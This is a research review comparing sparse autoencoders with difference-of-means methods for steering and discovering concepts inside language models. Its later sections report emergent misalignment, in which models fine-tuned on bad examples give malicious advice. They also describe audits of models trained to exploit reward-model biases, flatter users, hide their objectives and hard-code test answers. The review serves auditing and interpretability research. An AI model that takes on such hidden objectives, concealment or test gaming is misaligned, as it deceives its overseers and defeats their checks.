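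The table gives the percentage of answers in the right format, except for GSM8K and SVAMP, two sets of school maths problems, where it gives the percentage with the right number anywhere in the text. The last column gives the results when a few words in the prompt replaced steering.

| Task | SAE atom | Difference of means | Words in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 43.9 | 97.6 | 67.1 ("JSON") |
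| Lowercase | 92.2 | 95.6 | 80.0 (instruction) |
| Uppercase | 81.6 | 65.5 | 70.1 (instruction) |
| GSM8K, 2B model | 18.9 | 13.0 | 18.4 ("Since") |
| GSM8K, 9B model | 52.2 | 58.7 | 58.2 ("First") |
| SVAMP, 9B model | 70.8 | 56.0 | 68.3 ("to") |

Neither the SAE nor the difference of means is consistently better. They were about equal at making the model answer in one of ten languages. The SAE failed when the model had to include a particular word, because its most active atoms were nearly the same with and without the instruction. On SVAMP, steering with the difference of means lowered the 9B model's score below the 64.7% it got without steering.

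In the maths tasks, both methods may mainly be getting the model to start its answer in a helpful way. Adding one word to the prompt (last column) did about as well as the better method in all three maths rows. The push from the SAE also had to fade over about the first nine tokens, because a strong constant push made the model repeat "Since" without end. Xie instead takes the maths results as evidence that single atoms capture reasoning more precisely than averages do. Eight worked examples in the prompt beat everything else, with 69.7% on GSM8K for the larger model. All of these figures come from single runs.

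### A poor direction, a poor label or too little data?

An SAE could do worse in these comparisons because its atom is a poor direction for the concept, because the atom is good but its label is wrong, or because the other methods had labelled data. Better atom labels would fix the second problem but not the first.

Wrong labels are common. In the tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, one atom detected places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The atom that Xie used for uppercase text was labeled as being about rules in user agreements, which are often in capitals. In AxBench, an atom with a wrong label can score badly even if it steers perfectly, because the judge checks the steered text for the concept named in the label.

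A label can also correctly describe when a feature is active but not what it does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature of Qwen3-1.7B that was active when the model disclaimed human qualities, as in "as an AI". Without steering, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity contained such a disclaimer. Amplifying the feature should have produced more disclaimers. At a moderate strength, the answers instead sounded like those of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority were fully coherent. At twice that strength, the disclaimers had disappeared.

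Better labels would not be enough to make SAEs good at steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared automatic interpretability scores with AxBench steering scores for 90 SAEs from three models and found a rank correlation of about 0.3. Leaving ties aside, this means the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

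Access to labelled data explains the gap in detection better than the gap in steering. In AxBench, using labelled examples to choose a better SAE atom closed 90% of the detection gap between the SAE and the difference of means, so most of the original gap came from choosing the wrong atom. The rest seems to come from a limit of the atoms themselves, because SAE probes still did worse than ordinary probes when Kantamneni and colleagues gave both the same labels and let the SAE probes combine up to 128 atoms.

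Labelled examples alone are not enough for good steering. The difference of means uses them and scored only 0.158 at layer 31, almost the same as the SAE. ReFT-r1 also learns a single direction from labelled examples, but it scored 0.401. Its training takes account of the text the model goes on to produce, which may explain the higher score. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) supports this explanation. It tested a trained shift of the activations on the 500 AxBench concepts, and the shift came close to LoRA, at 0.064 against 0.073. These scores measure overlap with a reference answer, so they aren't comparable with the ratings above. The result suggests that adding a vector is good enough for steering when training has fitted the vector to the output.

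The evidence therefore suggests that SAEs scored very low on AxBench mainly because their features didn't match the concepts assigned to them. Many atoms have little effect on the output, many labels don't describe the effect, and AxBench averaged over all of them. Some atoms are good steering directions, but they don't help with a concept that has no such atom. None of these studies fixed the concepts in advance, gave every method the same labelled examples, and selected the SAE atom by its effect on the output. Until one does, someone with examples of a known concept has better reason to detect it with an ordinary probe, and to steer with a prompt or a trained direction, than to use an SAE.

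## Which description is better for finding what nobody has named?

A difference of means or a probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must think of the concept first. An SAE's dictionary contains thousands of candidate features that nobody specified in advance, and a researcher can search it for ones that help answer a question. This could make SAEs useful despite their weak results on known concepts, because people who investigate a misbehaving model often don't know what they are looking for.

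### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to reconcile the failures of SAEs with their successes. In the detection and steering tests where SAEs did badly, someone specifies a concept as input, such as "basketball player" or "Golden Gate Bridge", and the method has to act on it. In the studies where SAEs did well, the method produces the concept as output.

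One of those studies examined how a language model writes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". A feature for words that rhyme with "it" and a feature for "rabbit" were active as soon as the model had finished that line, and the second line ended in "rabbit". Interventions confirmed that the model had planned the ending. A probe for "rabbit" might have shown the same thing, but researchers would have had to suspect that the model was planning that word before they thought to train one.

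Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher can't say in advance that it answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. An editor knows what surprise is, for example, but may not know that surprising headlines get more clicks.

They also argue that mistakes matter less in discovery. If an atom for surprise misses half of all surprising headlines, it is a poor detector. But once researchers have gotten the idea from it, they can label the headlines for surprise directly and count the clicks without using the atom. This check can rule out wrong candidates, but it can't find those that a particular training run missed.

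### Other ways to propose candidates

Clusters and principal components also provide unlabeled candidates, and a language model can read the data and suggest what stands out. The case for SAEs therefore depends on how they compare with these alternatives.

Peng and colleagues rely mainly on a 2025 method by Movva and colleagues for finding what predicts an outcome, such as clicks on a headline or the party of a speaker in Congress. The method trains an SAE on text embeddings (vectors that each summarise a whole text), selects the atoms that best predict the outcome, and has a language model describe them. It needs labels for the outcome but not for the concept. A probe trained on the same click counts could also predict clicks, but its single direction would mix every reason people have for clicking.

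The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than selecting embedding dimensions directly, prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting phrases, and people rated its hypotheses more helpful. Movva is an author of both papers. Peng and colleagues don't list principal components among their baselines.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a broader comparison. They passed each document through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded the highest strength each of 65,536 SAE atoms reached. To compare two collections, they calculated the share of documents in which each atom was active and looked for the largest gaps. On two test collections with known differences, in film genre and in tone of voice, GPT-5 scored how well the top five atoms matched the true differences, with 1 meaning the same and 0.5 meaning related. The averages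 were 0.75 and 0.8.

They then compared Grok-4's answers to 1,000 chat prompts with those of nine other leading models of the time. Based on the SAE, Grok-4 appeared more likely to clarify ambiguities, and a language model's check of every answer found a gap of 20 percentage points. In the baselines, a language model read answers to the same prompt, proposed differences, and summarised or clustered them. The differences proposed using the SAE were larger on average, and the baselines cost two to eight times as much. The SAE pipeline also used a language model, to relabel the top 200 atoms and summarise them, so the test shows what a dictionary adds to a language model rather than which of the two is better.

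The language model also tended to propose broader qualities, such as "flawed reasoning", while the SAE proposed narrower ones, such as asking a clarifying question. Someone who wants a general account of a model's character might prefer the broader list. Kempf and colleagues (2026) are less favourable to SAEs, concluding that simple language-model baselines are competitive at describing how two models differ.

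SAEs had a clearer advantage in finding unexpected correlations within a collection. Jiang and colleagues measured how often two atoms i and j occur in the same document with normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = ln[p(i, j) / (p(i)p(j))] / [−ln p(i, j)]

The score is 0 if the atoms are independent and 1 if they only occur together. Suppose that in a collection of 1,000 texts, the atoms for Croatian and for emojis are active in the same ten texts and no others. The score is then ln 100/ln 100 = 1. If the emoji atom is also active in 90 other texts, the score falls to ln 10/ln 100 = 0.5. Jiang and colleagues kept only pairs whose labels had dissimilar meanings, to leave out obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

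The SAE method recovered artificial correlations, such as Croatian with many emojis, from ten texts hidden among 990 ordinary ones. A language model that read the whole collection found or missed them depending on the order of the texts. On real text, the correlated pairs from the SAE method were also more reliable when checked than those from the language model or a topic model.

This method computes an aggregate statistic over labeled atoms instead of raw coordinates, so a person can read the result. Jiang and colleagues were studying the documents, many of which other models had written, rather than Llama itself, so their atoms could be useful even if Llama never computes with them.

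### One behaviour, studied both ways

Researchers have used both kinds of description to explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad examples from one narrow area makes it misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and the model gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Training on bad advice has a similar effect. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money.

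Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause with an SAE trained on GPT-4o's middle layer. They already had 44 prompts that tend to bring out the misbehaviour and a language model to grade the answers. They narrowed down the dictionary's 2.1 million atoms as follows:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the prompts and compute the change in each atom's average strength.
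2. Keep the 1,000 atoms that increased most.
3. Steer the original model with each atom and keep the ten that cause the most misalignment, using strengths that leave no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. Read the passages that activate those ten atoms most strongly.

The atom with the strongest effect responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Many of the others respond to sarcasm or satire, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. Adding the toxic persona to GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that training on bad examples then strengthens the characters who would produce such examples.

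The toxic persona came only tenth when the atoms were ranked by increase, and none of the nine above it made the final list. The averages were enough to discard over 99.9% of the dictionary, but finding which of the remaining atoms affected the behaviour required steering.

The ranking itself is a difference of means. If we write each activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error e, average over the prompts for each model and subtract, the offset b cancels:

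μ_after − μ_before = Σ (z̄ᵢ,after − z̄ᵢ,before)dᵢ + (ē_after − ē_before)

The bars denote averages. The left-hand side is a single unlabeled vector, which the SAE splits into parts that mostly have labels. For example, if fine-tuning raises the toxic persona feature by 2 and the sarcastic advice feature by 1, the vector is 2d₁ + d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the two features' directions. The vector alone doesn't show that it has these two components. However, a different dictionary could split the same vector differently.

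Soligo and colleagues (2025) used a difference of means instead of an SAE. As Wang and colleagues describe it, they took one misaligned model and subtracted its mean activation on aligned answers from its mean activation on misaligned answers. Adding this vector to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing its direction from many other misaligned models made them more aligned. They could also find vectors for specific kinds of misbehaviour, but they first had to decide which kinds to look for.

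Building such a vector takes few examples. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) builds one from 50 pairs of answers, averaging over the tokens of each answer first so that long answers don't count for more. The paper cautions that the vector may also capture differences in content or style, and uses it only as a starting point for tracing what happens inside the model.

The two analyses agree that a direction in activation space can both cause and suppress emergent misalignment, and that it works across models fine-tuned on different data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) goes further and treats the results as evidence for one underlying "persona object", which it extracts before fine-tuning makes the model misaligned. But the two teams worked with different models, so nobody can compare their directions with a dot product. Wang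 and colleagues also found that different atoms cause different misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while an atom for satire did produce factual errors. A single mean difference could be a mixture of several such directions.

Both teams also needed to know about the misbehaviour in advance. Soligo and colleagues needed answers sorted into aligned and misaligned, and Wang and colleagues needed prompts and a grader for the same distinction. The SAE added an explanation that nobody had supplied, involving fictional villains and sarcasm. Wang and colleagues say they progressed faster with the SAE than with simpler methods based on representation engineering, but they don't report a measured comparison.

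### How much did they need to know?

Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data to find out whether the SAE could have revealed the problem without the 44 prompts. The toxic persona and three sarcasm atoms were still among the 100 that increased most. A person reading 100 labels might well have noticed them. But the steering step still requires a behaviour to measure, and Wang and colleagues don't know how well it would work without one. They also consider their case fairly easy, because the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the misaligned features should be among those that changed most.

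The toxic persona atom also gave early warning of misalignment. It became noticeably more active when 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Among the mixtures tested, misalignment first appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. A probe or mean difference might have given the same warning, since the atom's meaning was known by then.

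The choice of comparison model affects which atoms appear. A model fine-tuned on bad health advice differs from the original partly because it has seen more text about health. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) therefore compares it with a model fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, so that the effects of the field cancel. It takes the 200 atoms that increase most in each field, prioritises those that recur across fields, and selects among them by hand using their labels. This selection depends on people recognising a relevant label, so the method is less suited to finding a feature that nobody has words for.

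Comparing a model's average activations before and after a change in training can also reveal concepts nobody has named. The two groups of activations come from two versions of the model, so nobody has to label them for a concept. Minder and colleagues (2025) gave a language-model agent the differences between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and it inferred the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. Mean differences therefore require two groups of activations, but the concept that separates them need not be known in advance.

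### A blind audit

In the studies of emergent misalignment, the researchers already knew what was wrong with the model. Anthropic ran a stricter test in 2025, an auditing game in which four teams investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective. The organisers had trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models (the models that score answers during training), such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained Claude to exploit such biases and to hide that it was doing so.

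| Team | Access | Hours to discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, training data, no SAEs | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Never (over 14) | Over 70 |

Team 1's time is weaker evidence for SAEs than it looks, because it is the time of the most successful member of a larger group. The organisers had planned only one team with SAEs, but when one of its members solved the task in 90 minutes, they split it into that auditor's team (Team 1) and everybody else (Team 2). Team 3 solved the task without SAEs, and faster than Team 2. Team 4's failure doesn't show that SAEs were necessary, because the team also lacked the training data.

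The successful auditor had given the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and read through the active atoms. One atom responded to the invented documents. The organisers later found that an ordinary semantic search would have worked too. This method uses a small separate model, and no dictionary, to embed the query and each document, then ranks the documents by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. When the query was the same sentence, one of the invented documents ranked 20th, although only one document in 10,000 was invented.

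SAEs did better when the query was an example of the behaviour instead of a description. The search failed on a conversation in which Claude adds chocolate to a recipe, because it doesn't resemble a document about reward models, but the relevant atom was still active. That atom was also active on 96% of the markers that open the assistant's turn in ordinary conversations. This suggests the SAE revealed something about the model and not just about the wording of the query. But the people who ran these later tests knew the answer, so the tests don't show that a blind auditor would have thought to look there.

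The game was also unusually favourable to SAEs, because the invented documents stated the objective outright and were in the dictionary's training data. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have since released a replica of the model, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, for other researchers to test auditing methods on.

### A benchmark of hidden behaviours

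Four teams and one model are too small a sample to show which tools help. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or criticising AI regulation. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All then had milder or stronger training not to admit to the behaviour.

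They used an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of human auditors. The agent could talk to the model and use one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools, with success rates between 51.6% and 58.0%, didn't use activations. They had another language model write many varied prompts, such as the start of a document for the audited model to continue, and returned all the results. SAEs helped little on any type of model.

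Tools based on differences of activations had mixed results. One steering vector was the difference between activations on honest and dishonest answers, and the agent could compare the model's replies with and without it. Honesty is a known concept, but steering towards it might still reveal an unknown behaviour. This vector lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because steering often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have. Another vector came from prompts that began the model's reply with words likely to bring out a confession. On models with document training and milder secrecy training, this second vector beat conversation alone for 8 of the 14 behaviours.

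The SAE did best on the behaviour of opposing AI regulation. In one version of the model, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without the SAE and 8 of 16 with it, after seeing features related to regulation and criticism of government. With each of two tools that only prompted the model, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs. This version was one of the 12 models that Sheshadri and colleagues used to develop the tools, so even 8 of 16 may overstate how well the SAE works.

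Sometimes the SAE returned a good candidate and the agent failed to use it. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test answers. The SAE returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues think a more capable agent might close some of this gap, so the SAE results depend on the agent's skill as well as the dictionary's contents.

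The dictionary may also have been missing relevant features. The benchmark used a public SAE from the company Goodfire. Jiang and colleagues used Goodfire's SAE for the same layer of the same model and found labels for only 61,521 of its 65,536 atoms. They suggest that this may be because Goodfire had removed many harmful features.

The SAE tool in the benchmark also had no original model to compare with. It listed the most active atoms on 50 general prompts, most of which would be active in any version of Llama. Wang and colleagues used a before-and-after comparison to narrow 2.1 million atoms to 1,000 before interpreting any. An auditor with access to an earlier version of the model could do the same, so the benchmark's result is stronger evidence against reading a dictionary without a comparison than against using SAEs for discovery in general.
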